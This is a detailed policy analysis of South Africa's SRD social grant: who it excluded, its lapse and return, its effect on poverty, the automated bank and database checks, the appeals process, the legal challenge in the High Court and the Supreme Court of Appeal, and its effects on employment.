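Anyone receiving a social grant was ineligible for the SRD grant, and SASSA applied this rule to caregivers who collected the Child Support Grant, almost all of them women. That money was meant for the child, but SASSA treated it as the caregiver's own income. From June to October 2020 the government compensated caregivers with a separate payment of R500 each, which replaced the R300 top-up per child and went to 7.2 million people. It then ended this payment but kept paying the SRD grant.

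A mother of three with no other income had R1,820 a month until October and R1,320 from November, which was R330 for each member of the family. An unemployed man without children had R350 for himself. Gronbach and colleagues estimate that women received an average of R216 from the emergency grants in October 2020 and men R119. By early 2021 the averages were R70 for women and R140 for men. Women still received about 60% of the emergency grant money over the first 11 months, because the temporary top-ups were so large.

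The rules excluded these mothers, so they do not count as exclusion errors. But many of them clearly wanted the grant. When the government admitted caregivers in August 2021, women made up 59% of applicants in the first two weeks, up from 37% in the first round.

### Lapse and return

The government extended the grant twice in the first year, by three months each time. The finance minister, Tito Mboweni, had said from the start that it was temporary, and worried that recipients would become "agitated" when it ended. But the social development ministry wanted to move towards a permanent basic income. *Redistributive politics and the temporalities of crisis* (Fouksman and Dawson, 2023) partly attributes the short, late extensions to this disagreement.

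The grant ended on 30 April 2021, when more than four in ten people who wanted work had none. Campaigners warned that ending it would cause instability. In July, more than 300 people died in six days of looting and unrest. On 25 July Ramaphosa announced that the grant would return, citing the unrest and a third wave of infections. Payments resumed at the end of August, with no back pay, so someone who had relied on the grant lost R1,050.

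Many commentators, including government officials, named poverty and unemployment among the causes of the unrest. Nobody has shown that the grant's lapse caused the unrest, and the rioters were not explicitly demanding the grant. Fouksman and Dawson point out that there were no protests at post offices when payments stopped. The pressure to keep the grant came mainly from professional campaign groups and lawyers.

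In an October 2020 survey of 117 residents of Jeppestown, a poor inner-city part of Johannesburg, 84% supported the new grant and 74% wanted a permanent one for all unemployed people. When they had to choose a single policy, only 7% picked unemployment grants, while 34% picked government work programmes, 28% business funding and 24% free training. One neighbourhood is not representative of the country, but the answers suggest that people can support a grant and still prefer a job.

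### Effects on poverty

Howson and colleagues cite an early estimate that the grant kept 2 to 2.8 million people out of food poverty during the lockdown. Goldman and colleagues reached a similar result with a model. They took a 2014/15 household survey, updated incomes and population, and moved enough people out of work to match the pandemic's job losses. They then simulated paying R350 a month to 9.5 million eligible adults chosen at random. This reduced the share of people below the food poverty line from 25.3% to 21.3%, a drop of about 2.4 million people.

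The economist Ihsaan Bassier worked on both estimates, so they are not independent. The model assumes that the grant does not change people's behaviour and that it reaches many more adults than SASSA paid in the first year. Scaling the result down to 6 million recipients gives about 1.5 million people lifted above the poverty line, so 2 to 2.8 million may be too high for the lockdown period. But this scaling is crude, because the lockdown had pushed many households just below the line, where a small payment is most likely to lift them above it.

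The number of people lifted above the poverty line leaves out much of a small grant's effect. R350 cannot lift an adult with no other money to a food poverty line of R585, and most recipients shared it with their households. The poverty gap, which measures how far below the line people are, includes these smaller gains. In the same model, the poverty gap fell by 28%, while the number of people in food poverty fell by 16%. A government assessment in 2021 found that 93% of recipients had spent some of the grant on food.

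Some of the money went to people in better-off households because SASSA assessed applicants individually, without considering the rest of their household. In early 2021, 31% of recipients lived in the poorest quarter of households, 31% in the next quarter and 15% in the richest quarter. These figures come from the same phone survey, which lost many of its original participants.

Goldman and colleagues also estimate that if every eligible adult had applied and SASSA had wrongly refused about a third of them, 1.7 million more people would have been in food poverty than if its checks had been accurate. At their preferred error rate of 15%, the increase would have been less than half as large.

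The grant was still reducing poverty after the lockdowns ended. Orkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Proposal for the extension, redesign, and repurposing of the special COVID-19 Social* that without it 13.6 million people, just under a quarter of the population, would have less than R624 a month, the 2021 food poverty line.

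## The online application and the monthly bank check

In March 2022 SASSA approved 10.9 million of 15.8 million SRD applications. In April it approved 5.6 million of 8.1 million, according to High Court judge Twala (2025) in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. The number of approvals has never returned to its March level.

Between those two months the government moved the grant from disaster law to the Social Assistance Act and required everyone already on it to reapply at short notice. It also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350 a month and applied it to all applicants, where the old limit had applied only to people who appealed. Twala blames the stricter criteria for the fall, but SASSA approved 69% of applications in both months, so nearly all of the drop came from people who did not reapply. Some may have stayed away because they knew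 about the R350 limit, and others probably never heard that they had to reapply.

The Black Sash, a human rights organisation, went to court over the R350 limit, and the government settled by raising it to R624, then the food poverty line, from August 2022. The limit has not changed since and is now 72% of the food poverty line, so an applicant has to be poorer to qualify today than in 2022.

Applications recovered to 14 million in March 2023 and reached 17.4 million by September 2024 (Baduza, Howson and colleagues, 2025, *The pitfalls of poverty targeting*). Approvals stayed at around 8 million, so the approval rate fell from 69% to about half. The April 2022 episode was mostly due to people having to reapply, but this slower decline in the approval rate has more to do with the checks that SASSA now runs every month.

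### The form and the phone

Under the 2022 regulations, people can apply for the SRD grant only on SASSA's electronic platform, while applicants for every other grant can go to a SASSA office. The SRD form is still only in English, which is the main home language in about 9% of South African households. In 2023, 21% of households had no internet access of any kind.

The form asks for more than SASSA needs to apply its rules. It asks how the applicant would get basic necessities without the grant, and how much money they received last month, including gifts and help from anyone. A person with no income must be living on something, so an honest answer could count against them. In June 2022 SASSA gave a "self-exclusionary response" as the reason for 25% of its refusals. It no longer lists that reason, but it has not explained how much the answers affect its decisions.

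Applicants also have to give a cellphone number. This causes problems because SASSA sends all its messages to that number, and many people apply on a relative's or neighbour's phone or later lose their number. Some of the messages contain a link that opens only on a smartphone with a good camera. One woman Howson and colleagues interviewed had no phone. When she went to a SASSA office to ask why her money had stopped, staff told her to look on the internet.

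SASSA has since added some help. National Treasury's lawyer told the Supreme Court of Appeal in August 2026 that applicants could use email, call centres, outreach events and self-service kiosks at SASSA offices, according to allAfrica's *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (2026).

### The databases and the bank check

SASSA reassesses each application every month. It first checks the applicant against largely the same government databases that led to the wrong refusals of 2020 and 2021. SASSA said at a hearing that it now gets updates more often, but its lawyer accepted there that outdated entries still exclude some people.

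Since June 2022, SASSA has run the bank check on every applicant. *A peak behind South Africa's digitalised grants system*, an investigation by May (2026) for the campaign group Open Secrets, found that commercial banks do this work under contract to SASSA and the Department of Social Development. An automated system adds up all the money that entered the applicant's account in one month. If the total is above R624, SASSA refuses the grant for that month and records the reason as "alternative income source identified".

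The regulations limit the grant to people without enough "income or financial support", and SASSA treats every deposit as one or the other. Suppose an applicant's account receives three payments in a month:

- R300 in wages for a few days' work
- R200 from a relative, for food
- R150 that she is holding for a savings club

These deposits total R650, which is R26 over the limit, so SASSA refuses her. Yet she earned only R300, and the R150 isn't hers to spend. Had her employer paid in cash, the account would have shown R350 and she would have passed, with the same amount to live on. The bank check therefore refuses people who have innocent reasons for money passing through their accounts, and it misses people who earn in cash.

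The bank check can also count the same money twice. If a man earns R1,000 and sends his wife R650 for groceries, their accounts show R1,650 coming in and SASSA refuses them both, even though each has only R500 to live on, which is below the limit. *Flawed SASSA Grant Algorithms Deepen Inequality and Violate Constitutional Rights* (2026), an opinion piece on allAfrica, gives the example of an unemployed person who fails the check after collecting relatives' contributions towards a funeral.

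The data are also two months old. A lawyer for the state disclosed in court that SASSA assesses an October application on deposits made in August. A woman who loses her job at the end of August therefore fails the October check and has to wait until November, when SASSA checks September, a month with no deposits. But someone who starts a job in October keeps the grant for October and November, which must make it a little easier to take the job.

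### The cliff at R624

The grant pays the full R370 to anyone whose deposits are within the R624 limit and nothing to anyone over it. An applicant with R600 in deposits has R970 with the grant. If her deposits rise to R650, she loses the grant and ends up R320 worse off. Anyone whose deposits fall between R624 and R994 has less in total than someone with exactly R624, who still gets the grant.

A government could instead reduce the grant gradually as income rises. That would remove the cliff, but SASSA would then need to know how much each person earns, not just whether they are above or below R624. Bank deposits are already a poor guide to whether someone is above or below that limit.

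The number of people who turn down work because of the cliff is unknown. It is easier to see how the cliff could push people to take their pay in cash. One survey respondent said a casual employer had paid into his account only because the employer had no time to withdraw cash, which suggests that the respondent usually preferred cash. Others failed the check in a month when a relative had sent them money to travel to a job interview or start a small business.

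### Payment and identity checks

Approval does not guarantee payment. Between March and September 2023, 10% to 15.5% of approved applicants, roughly a million people, went unpaid each month. In the first year of the grant, the share was 1% to 9%.

Much of this began with payment methods that failed. In May 2023 SASSA reported that 350,000 people were waiting for phone payments that never started. Another 500,000 were waiting for Postbank, which could not verify the identity of anyone who had applied after April 2022. SASSA and Postbank then phased out post office payments between December 2023 and April 2024. Recipients can now use their own bank account or collect the money at a supermarket chain. Anyone still registered for a defunct method has to change it through a texted link, and some people have waited months for the text.

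In March 2024 the government let SASSA cancel any payment that had been pending for over 90 days if it judged the person "untraceable", which in practice usually means that they did not respond to a text message.

Identity checks have become a further hurdle. SASSA gives applicants a fraud risk score, based partly on data from banks, and asks those with a high score to verify their identity by facial recognition. It asks the same of people who want to change their phone number or bank details, and it widened its use of these checks in June 2024. The applicant follows a texted link and takes a photograph, which the system compares with the Home Affairs record. SAnews' *SRD grant beneficiaries urged to verify identity to avoid delays* (2025) reports that applicants have 72 hours to use the link, though they can also go to a SASSA office.

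The photo comparison works for people with a smart ID card. Many South Africans have the older green identity book, which is legally valid but has no digital photograph linked to it, and SASSA's call centre told some of them that they could not complete the check. A smart card costs R140, or 38% of one month's grant, and requires two trips to a Home Affairs office. Home Affairs can take months to issue one, and SASSA may cancel the pending money after 90 days. In July 2024 the target for issuing new cards was cut by a third because the budget had fallen.

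### Appeals without evidence

An applicant who thinks SASSA is wrong has 90 days to appeal online to a tribunal. As in 2020, applicants cannot add evidence, and the appeal only repeats the automated check. The application form has no space for explaining a deposit either, so the woman holding R150 for her savings club has nowhere to say so.

From June to October 2022, between half a million and 1.5 million people a month appealed against a refusal based on their means, and all of them lost. In the 2023/24 financial year, 98% of 10 million appeals failed. An appeal reruns the same check on the same data, which will confirm a wrong refusal as readily as a right one, so the 98% does not show whether the refusals were accurate. Officials nonetheless presented it as an achievement, saying that better data checks had caught people who did not qualify.

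The state's lawyers conceded in the High Court that the appeal process was too narrow. The Institute for Economic Justice's *Draft amendments to the Social Relief of Distress grant regulations* (2026) criticised the state for still banning new evidence in appeals more than a year later.

### A survey of people who missed out

The best evidence on how eligible people lose the grant comes from Howson and colleagues at that institute, a think tank. In 2024 they surveyed 900 adults and interviewed 58 people, in rural North West and in and around Durban. Everyone in the survey was the right age for the grant, had an income below the upper-bound poverty line, and had gone without the grant in at least one month between December 2023 and February 2024. The researchers asked about each month's income and support and judged for themselves who met the official rules.

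They judged that 76% did. The Institute for Economic Justice's *The Pitfalls of Poverty Targeting* (2024) gives the monthly averages for what happened to them:

| Average month, December 2023 to February 2024 | People |
|---|---|
| Surveyed | 900 |
| Eligible, by the researchers' assessment | 683 |
| Eligible and approved by SASSA | 136 |
| Eligible, approved and paid | 71 |

The sample consists only of people for whom something had gone wrong, because the researchers screened out everyone who had received the grant in all three months. It can show what goes wrong but not how often this happens nationally, so the result does not mean that SASSA fails to pay 90% of eligible people.

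Refusal was the biggest reason eligible people went without the grant. In the survey, 361 people had applied and met the rules in all three months but were not approved in any of them. SASSA gave "alternative income source" as the reason for 71% of the refusals respondents reported, but only 24% of the sample had means above the limit. Another 11% of refusals were for failed identity checks, though fewer than 3% of eligible respondents had no valid document.

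The researchers asked people who had failed the bank check, despite reporting little or no income, what the deposits were for. Of the 230 transfers they sorted, the largest group, 68, was help with household shopping from a partner or relative, some of whom lived in the same home. Another 51 were money the account holder had received for somebody else, such as child maintenance or payments to a mother whose bank card was lost. Only 31 came from work. These numbers are rough, because most people who had failed the check said that no money had come in at all. The researchers suspect that people were confused and thought the question was about the grant itself.

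Of the 575 people who had received nothing in the three months, 144 (25%) had not applied at any time since April 2022, though about 70% of these non-applicants were eligible. Their most common reasons were thinking they did not qualify (23%), not knowing how to apply (18%), having no device to apply on (15%), and expecting SASSA to refuse them (12%).

In the 2021 round, far more people missed out because they didn't apply than because they were wrongly refused. In the survey, wrongful refusal was the more common reason. Part of the change is probably real, because the number of applications has since risen to about the number of eligible people. But part must come from how the researchers recruited their sample, since people who follow grant news online have mostly applied. They recruited 638 of the 900 participants through Facebook and another 150 through the Black Sash and #PayTheGrants,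 a grant recipients' movement.

On average, 44.5% of approved grants in the sample went unpaid. The national figure a few months earlier was 10% to 15.5%, which gives a rough idea of how much the way the sample was selected inflates such numbers. Most of those who weren't paid said they did not know why. Others said that SASSA had flagged them as a fraud risk (12%), that the Postbank problems had affected them (8%), or that their bank details were wrong (7%). Of 542 people who had appealed at least once, 5.9% had ever won.

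The form also confused people. Of the eligible respondents, 37 answered yes when asked whether they lived in a government institution, an answer that disqualifies an applicant. Most of them lived in public housing, such as a house built under the state's housing programme, and only one lived in anything like an institution.

Eligible women were less likely than men to be approved, perhaps because fathers pay child maintenance into their accounts. Rural people, people with green identity books, and people who had applied on someone else's phone were also less likely to be approved. Having a bank account made people more likely to apply and to receive the money but apparently less likely to be approved, perhaps because the bank check can find deposits only where there is an account. The researchers' slides are inconsistent about this last result.

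There are reasons to be careful with the headline figure. The institute campaigns for a universal basic income and was suing the government over these rules at the time. The sample had too many women and far too many college and university graduates (27%, against 5.5% of actual applicants), which, as the researchers point out, probably understates the digital barriers. Income is self-reported, and the researchers trust the answers on the grounds that respondents had nothing to gain by lying. This is not entirely convincing, since people who have lost a grant may well describe their circumstances as they would to SASSA.

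The definition of income matters more. The researchers let respondents decide what the word meant, and most people would leave out R650 that a sister sent for their mother's medicine, but SASSA counts it. Many of these refusals were therefore exclusion errors under the researchers' definition but correct under SASSA's. The High Court has since sided with the narrower definition of income, and the government has appealed.

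### Half of those eligible

Eligibility and budget figures give a rough national estimate of how many eligible people went without the grant, with no need for a survey of applicants. Orkin and colleagues estimated that about 16.5 million adults met the grant's rules in 2022. Other estimates for the same period range from 16 million to 18.3 million, the figure the social development minister cited. For 2023/24, National Treasury budgeted enough to pay 8.5 million people a month. Even if every payment had gone to someone eligible, 8 million eligible adults, or 48%, would have gone without.

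The actual share of eligible people without the grant was higher. SASSA paid 7.5 million people in September 2023, which leaves out 55% of the estimated 16.5 million who were eligible, and more if some of those it paid were not. That estimate comes from a 2014/15 survey, and the frozen income limit has probably reduced the number since, so the share can't be stated more exactly than "about half". This is a different figure from the "33% database error rate" that campaigners put to the appeal court, according to allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026). The 33% seems to come from the 2021 database estimates and is of little use for judging the bank check.

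The regulations require SASSA to stop paying when the money runs out, but it has never had to. Officially, every refusal is because the applicant does not qualify, not because of the budget. Yet approvals have stayed close to the number the budget allows while applications rose by several million. Baduza and colleagues say the reason is unclear. The applicants in the court case alleged that the department designed the barriers to keep within its budget. National Treasury denied this, saying the measures are there only to exclude people who do not qualify.

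Part of the match may come from how the budget is set. National Treasury allocated R44 billion for 2022/23, enough for about 10.5 million people, but SASSA spent only R30.3 billion after the April 2022 reapplication. The budget fell to R36 billion the next year and R33.6 billion the year after. Treasury told the court that it takes the previous year's spending into account. If so, when people fall out of the system one year, the next year's budget is lower, even if nobody intends it.

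### The government's reasons

The government's lawyers told the appeal court that about 15 million people were on the SRD system, and that handling their cases by hand would cause "administrative paralysis". SASSA has to decide every case again each month, because the regulations describe the grant as temporary relief. In Treasury's view, refitting SASSA's offices to take applications would replace an efficient process with a worse one. The department added that a person without a smartphone could borrow one from friends, relatives or, in rural areas, the chief. A borrowed phone works for the application, but much less well for the months of text messages that follow.

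Treasury called the bank check an invaluable reform because no other method gives such reliable proof of what an individual receives. Treasury has a point when the check is compared with SASSA's 2020 methods, which showed only whether a person's name was on a list. A bank check at least uses recent information about actual money. Treasury also argued that if SASSA ignored loans and gifts, the grant's cost could rise by up to R60 billion a year. That looks too high. At R370 a month, R60 billion would pay for 13.5 million more people. With the 8 million or so already on the grant, the total would be about 21.5 million, more than even the government's own estimate of 18.3 million adults below the limit.

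Fraud is a problem, and identity theft may be the worst part of it. In December 2024, GroundUp said it suspected that SRD fraud was very large, but it had too little information to estimate its size. Criminals had been able to use computer programs to send thousands of requests to SASSA's website. Each application in a stolen identity takes public money, and it can also block the identity's real owner from getting the grant. SASSA says it has since limited the number of requests from one device and cut off outside access to its application system. It refused to audit all existing applications, saying this would not help.

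The bank check does little against such theft, because a thief who picks an identity with no income will pass it. Facial recognition is a much better defence, and GroundUp itself wanted banks to accept SRD payments only for customers whose fingerprint or face they had verified. The objection to SASSA's version is that anyone the system flags needs the right card, the right phone and the same number as before, and loses the money if any of them is missing.

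*Biometrics, verification curb social grant fraud* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that National Treasury attributes savings of R13.1 billion to biometric enrolment and verification across all grants. Such savings include money no longer paid to thieves and may also include money no longer paid to eligible people who failed a check.

Daily Maverick's *Digital Profiteers (Part 3)* (2026), from the same Open Secrets series, notes that the banks charge fees for verifying income and that the arrangement puts recipients' data at risk.

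### Other ways to decide who qualifies

The institute proposes that SASSA accept a signed declaration of income and audit a random sample. *Navigating the COVID-19 Special R350 Social Relief of Distress (SRD) Grant* (Makhanya 2025), a policy brief from the Human Sciences Research Council, a state research body, also suggests self-declaration with follow-up audits. SASSA long accepted sworn statements for the Child Support Grant, and that grant reached most eligible children.

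The Child Support Grant's income limit is high enough that few people have a reason to lie about their income, but the SRD limit is so low that many who fail it are nearly as poor as those who pass. They would be strongly tempted to declare an income of R600 to qualify. Audits would have to be frequent enough to worry them, and even a 2% sample of 17.4 million applicants would be about 350,000 cases a year. A penalty heavy enough to deter lying would also fall on very poor people.

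Money is the bigger obstacle to more accurate checks. If SASSA had believed everyone who had applied by September 2024, the grant would have cost about R77 billion a year, more than twice its budget. The current checks, whatever their purpose, keep the number of recipients near what Treasury will fund. A more accurate method would find millions more people who qualify under the existing rules, and the government would then have to pay them or openly lower the income limit.

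Help in person is cheaper and less contentious. Makhanya recommends local help desks, applications by text message, and forms that people can hand in at community centres. The campaigners' lawyer told the appeal court that only the minority of new applicants who cannot manage online would need an office, so "administrative paralysis" seems unlikely. In-person help would do nothing for someone who applies successfully and then fails the bank check. Letting people explain a deposit on appeal would help them, but SASSA would need staff to read the explanations. With 10 million appeals a year, that is a serious objection, at least until fewer wrong refusals bring the number down.

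The government has asked researchers to look for a better test. J-PAL's *Targeting South Africa's Social Relief of Distress Grant*, from a research network that specialises in trials of anti-poverty programmes, describes a study that the Presidency and the Department of Social Development requested. The researchers call the present bank test "crude". They will survey a nationally representative sample of households on income, assets and consumption, to establish who is actually poor. They will then link the answers to administrative records and see how well each of several methods picks out the same people:

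- **Self-targeting** relies on people who do not need the grant choosing not to claim it, for instance because claiming takes effort.
- **A proxy means test** estimates income from things that are easier to observe, such as housing or family size.
- **Linked administrative data** would draw on government records, a more careful version of what SASSA does now.
- **Satellite images** can help predict which areas are poor.
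- **Machine learning** would combine several of these sources and learn from the survey which patterns go with poverty.

Follow-up phone surveys will track how people move in and out of poverty and how well each method keeps up with those changes, which is very important for a grant that SASSA reassesses every month. The government intends to use the recommended method nationally from mid-2027.

A survey of this kind should also allow a proper estimate of the national exclusion rate, which nobody has had since the bank check began. It will be less useful for finding out who cannot apply at all, since the plan is to keep applications, targeting and payments fully digital. Self-targeting is a particular worry because the effort of claiming already discourages many people with no phone, little schooling and no bank account, who need the money most. Machine learning might well sort people more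 accurately than a R624 cut-off, but it could leave refused applicants with even less idea of what to dispute. At the moment they can at least check their bank statements to see which deposit led to the refusal.

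## The court challenge to the grant's rules

In January 2025 a High Court judge in Pretoria struck down most of the rules that keep people off the SRD grant, along with the R370 payment, which he found too low. The government appealed, and the rules are still in force. The April 2026 regulations kept the 2022 qualifying criteria, according to Legal Academy's *Social Relief of Distress Grant* (2026). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled three months later, according to Damons's *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (2026).

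### The right in section 27

Section 27 of the Constitution gives everyone a right of access to food and water, and to social assistance if they cannot support themselves. The state must take reasonable measures, "within its available resources", to achieve the "progressive realisation" of each right over time. A poor person can therefore ask a court whether the government's policy is reasonable and whether it is improving, but cannot sue for a particular sum. Letting a benefit shrink counts against the government. National Treasury accepted in the High Court that grants have to keep pace with inflation to avoid going backwards, but said this duty depended on having the money.

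The Constitutional Court has ruled several times on how far a shortage of money excuses the state, and Judge Twala of the High Court drew on those rulings. In *Khosa* (2004) the Court opened grants to permanent residents, whom the law had excluded, partly because including them would add less than 2% to the cost of grants. In *Blue Moonlight* (2011), a case about housing for people facing eviction, it held that the City of Johannesburg could not use a lack of money as an excuse when it should have planned for the need. But in *Mazibuko* (2009) it upheld the same city's free water allowance. The Court said that the Constitution does not demand "an impossible standard of perfection", but that a government must be able to explain its policy and must keep revising it.

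### From the 2022 case to the 2025 judgment

Black Sash sued in 2022 over the grant's income limit, online-only applications, the bank check overriding other evidence, and the ban on new evidence in appeals. The lawsuit got the limit raised to R624, and Black Sash withdrew it after the government also stopped giving the bank check priority, so no judge ruled on online-only applications or the ban on new evidence.

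The Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ) and #PayTheGrants revived both in July 2023. SERI's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister for Social Development*, a case page from their lawyers, lists nine grounds of challenge, and IEJ counts 79 affidavits from grant applicants. SASSA and the social development minister did not answer the applicants' accounts of wrong refusals and missed payments, so the government will find it hard to dispute those facts now. SASSA and the minister left most of the defence to National Treasury, which joined the case in August 2024, and Twala wrote that they had "totally abdicated their responsibilities".

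Treasury's main defence was that the SRD grant is temporary, so the state may treat it differently from other grants. Twala held that the grant is permanent and has the same legal status as the others, because it has come under the same law, the Social Assistance Act, since 2022. Much of the judgment depends on this conclusion, because if the SRD grant is like the others, the state needs a good reason to treat its applicants worse.

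This step is open to dispute. The Act lists "social relief of distress", which meant short-term emergency help long before 2020. The regulations describe the recipient as "a person in need of temporary assistance", and the payment has an end date that the minister has to extend every year. South Africa may well need a permanent grant for unemployed adults, but that does not prove that Parliament has created one. The finding is also part of the judge's reasoning, not one of his 20 orders.

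### The orders on access

**Online applications.** Twala added the words "or at the offices of the Agency" to the regulation, so that people could also apply in person. He found no reasonable justification for denying SRD applicants the help that SASSA staff give everyone else. Some eligible people in rural areas have no smartphone, no computer skills or no signal, and the government was already piloting an alternative. He also wrote that most people in need have no smartphone or internet access, but he cited no figures, and millions of people had applied electronically. The order does not depend on that claim, because excluding a minority for no good reason is enough to justify it.

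SASSA counts every deposit as income or financial support. Judge Twala held that "income" means regular money from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means other regular money that benefits the recipient and that they have a legal right to receive. He reasoned that section 27 of the Constitution makes the state responsible for supporting poor people, even when a relative chooses to help. Under this reading, money held for a savings club or a relative's help with food would no longer count against an applicant.

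The definition goes too far the other way, though. Someone who earns R5,000 a month from odd jobs may have no *regular* income, and someone whose sister sends R5,000 every month has no legal right to it, so both could qualify. Treasury rightly argued that leaving out substantial gifts and loans would produce senseless results. A rule that counted irregular earnings and ignored gifts only up to some amount would have avoided the problem.

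The judge did let SASSA keep asking applicants about gifts and how they get by, as long as it counts only money that meets his definition. The government later removed the screening questionnaire from the regulations anyway, as the April 2025 text of the Department of Social Development's *Regulations Relating to COVID-19 Social Relief of Distress, 2022* (2022) shows.

**Database and bank checks.** Twala struck down both. The two sides agreed that the databases were out of date, and he called it "absurd" to expect applicants to correct the government's own records. He rejected the bank check because it counts money regardless of why it arrived, and noted that SASSA had called it a blunt instrument in its own reports. The bank check is also arbitrary in a way he did not mention, because the regulations have SASSA assess each account separately. An applicant who receives R600 in each of two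 accounts passes, while one who receives R650 in a single account fails.

The IEJ and #PayTheGrants had offered a milder alternative, under which SASSA would ignore the bank results until it had fixed the faults, but the judge went further. He agreed that such a large grant needs safeguards against fraud, but his order would leave hardly any. The regulations used to list a declaration by the applicant, a questionnaire and the automated checks as ways to test applicants' means. With the questionnaire gone and the checks struck down, only the declaration would remain.

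The judge also concluded that the government intended the checks to reduce the number of recipients and save money, which Treasury denied. He inferred this motive largely from the checks' effects and from Treasury's warning about the cost of a narrower definition of income. This evidence is weaker than the accounts of wrong refusals, but the checks could be unreasonable whatever the motive.

**Appeals.** The regulation said that applicants "may not" submit new evidence, and Twala deleted the "not", a change that the government had already conceded.

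**Payment subject to funds.** Treasury argued that the objection to capping payments at the year's budget was speculative because the money had never run out. The judge replied that the money had lasted only because the other rules kept eligible people out. He found it "unconscionable" to accept that 18.3 million people qualified but budget for 10.5 million. The gap was wider by the time he ruled, because the budget had shrunk since 2022/23 and was enough for only about 8 million. His order covers only one of the two clauses that make payment depend on available funds, so the government could try to rely on the other.

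SASSA blamed teething problems and wrong bank details for its failure to pay many approved applicants. Twala declared the failure unlawful and gave SASSA four months to produce a plan. The IEJ and #PayTheGrants could return to court if they were unhappy with how SASSA carried it out.

### The shrinking grant

The judge also found that the frozen payment and income limit breached section 27. He compared the R350 grant with the 2023 food poverty line of R760. The fall in the payment's value relative to the food poverty line is larger over the grant's whole life. When the grant began, R350 was 60% of the line, or 58% on the figures Stats SA revised in 2025, which the table uses.

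| Year | Monthly grant | Food poverty line | Grant as share of line | R624 income limit as share of line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | R350 | R603 | 58% | not yet in force |
| 2022 | R350 | R680 | 51% | 92% |
| 2023 | R350 | R777 | 45% | 80% |
| 2024 | R370 | R816 | 45% | 76% |
| 2025 | R370 | R855 | 43% | 73% |
| 2026 | R370 | R868 | 43% | 72% |

The grant would have to be about R504 today to cover the same share of the food poverty line as it did in 2020. The applicants argue that it would have passed R470 if it had kept up with general inflation, according to Daily Maverick's report on the appeal.

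The government had raised other grants every year but had called any increase in the SRD grant unaffordable. It then added R20 in 2024, and did not tell the court how it had chosen that figure or where the money came from. It also could not explain why it no longer tied the income limit to the food poverty line. Twala accepted that judges should not set budgets. He did not choose new amounts, but ordered the minister to produce a plan for raising the grant and the income limit that took account of inflation, the poverty lines and the need to include everyone living in poverty. He gave the government four months to correct the problems, though it had asked for two years.

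### The appeal

In March 2025 Twala allowed the government to appeal against his whole judgment because of the case's complexity and importance. GroundUp's *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant* (2025) reports that the IEJ and #PayTheGrants had wanted him to limit the appeal to certain orders. In South Africa an appeal normally suspends the order, so even the change the government had conceded did not take effect. IEJ's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026) accuses the government of refusing to comply with the High Court. The government probably did not legally have to comply yet, but it could have chosen to accept new evidence in applicants' appeals.

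Gilbert Marcus, representing Treasury, told the appeal judges that the High Court had intruded on the government's power to decide how to spend limited money, and had not properly weighed the evidence that no more money was available. GroundUp reported that he put the cost of what the campaigners wanted at R93 billion to R139 billion a year, though Daily Maverick reported an upper figure of R109 billion. He said more spending on grants would come at the expense of other priorities, including creating jobs.

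Jason Brickhill, for the IEJ and #PayTheGrants, replied that Treasury had presented the maximum cost without context. The R20 increase in 2024 had cost about R2 billion, less than 1% of the social assistance budget. His clients wanted similar increases, closer to inflation. In 2023 the Department of Social Development had considered a grant of R430 to R663, with an income limit of up to R1,417.

Brickhill's figures cover only the small cost of raising the grant with inflation, not the larger cost of admitting everyone who qualifies. About 10 million people meet the government's own test but do not get the grant. Paying them R370 a month would cost about R44 billion a year, more than the government now spends on the grant. *Khosa* offers limited help here because the Constitutional Court was dealing with a cost increase of less than 2%.

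His better argument was that a tight budget can never justify *arbitrary* exclusion. If the government can afford only 8 million grants, it should change the eligibility rules openly, so that people at least know why they get nothing. This would also be harder for the government, which would have to defend a lower income limit in public and explain why the cut was not a step backwards under section 27.

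Herman van Eeden, representing the department and SASSA, warned that payments would stop while SASSA redesigned the system. This is an unconvincing objection to in-person applications, because only a minority of new applicants would need them. The judges seemed doubtful too. Pieter Meyer asked why SASSA's offices could not help people "without the means to even buy a cellphone", and Wendy Hughes asked what had changed since lockdown. The government pointed to its self-service kiosks, but Brickhill said only some offices had them.

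Van Eeden's warning is a stronger objection to the order on checks. SASSA would have to decide about 15 million cases a month with little evidence beyond applicants' declarations. The High Court also declared the R370 and R624 figures invalid and did not suspend that order while the minister worked on new ones. Read literally, the order would have left SASSA with no lawful amount to pay.

The Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, joined the case as a friend of the court. It argued that people refused by an automated system are owed individual reasons they can understand. This argument was not among the nine grounds of challenge.

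### Extended a year at a time

The grant's legal status has probably helped it survive. It lapsed for months in 2021, when it still fell under disaster law. Moving it to the Social Assistance Act allowed it to continue after the state of disaster ended, and it has not lapsed since. But the government still extends it a year at a time, most recently to March 2028, and politics may have protected it as much as law. IEJ notes that during the 2025 dispute over a VAT increase, the finance minister, Enoch Godongwana, reportedly said he would not need to raise any tax if he were allowed to cut the SRD grant.

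The law has done much less for the grant's value, and the payment and the income limit are still frozen. Damons reports that the case has even delayed the permanent grant meant to replace this one, because Treasury insisted that the department wait for the ruling.

Twala held that SRD applicants should get the same treatment as people on other grants. Since then, according to IEJ, Treasury has used conditions on SASSA's budget to extend bank and database checks to the grants for children, disabled people and pensioners. The checks make treatment more equal by making those grants harder to keep.

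## What the SRD grant does to job search and employment

For decades unemployed adults had no grant, partly because governments expected cash to discourage them from working. Studies of the SRD grant suggest that a payment this small does not discourage work. In the two main studies, recipients looked for work slightly more than similar people without the grant. They were also more likely to have a job at first, but this advantage disappeared by their third quarter on the grant.

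### Why cash could raise or lower work

The basic economic model of work predicts that people use extra income to take more free time, so they work less. Studies of lottery winners in Sweden and the Netherlands, which Baird, McKenzie and Özler (2018) cite, fit this prediction. But the SRD grant of R350 was only about 6% of the median monthly wage, so few people could have given up a job for it. A much larger payment might have a different effect. *The Employment Effects of Generous and Unconditional Cash Support* (2023) reports that low-income families offered a generous transfer in a Spanish trial were 20% less likely to work two years later.

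The basic model leaves out the cost of finding work, which cash can cover, as it seems to have done for single mothers on the Child Support Grant. It also leaves out how hard it is for poor people to take the risk of starting a business. A woman who spends her last R300 on stock and can't sell it has nothing left for food, but she may take that risk if she knows that R350 will arrive next month. Baird and colleagues' review, *The Effects of Cash Transfers on Adult Labor Market Outcomes*, found that transfers meant for job search or starting a business tended to increase work and earnings, probably for these reasons.

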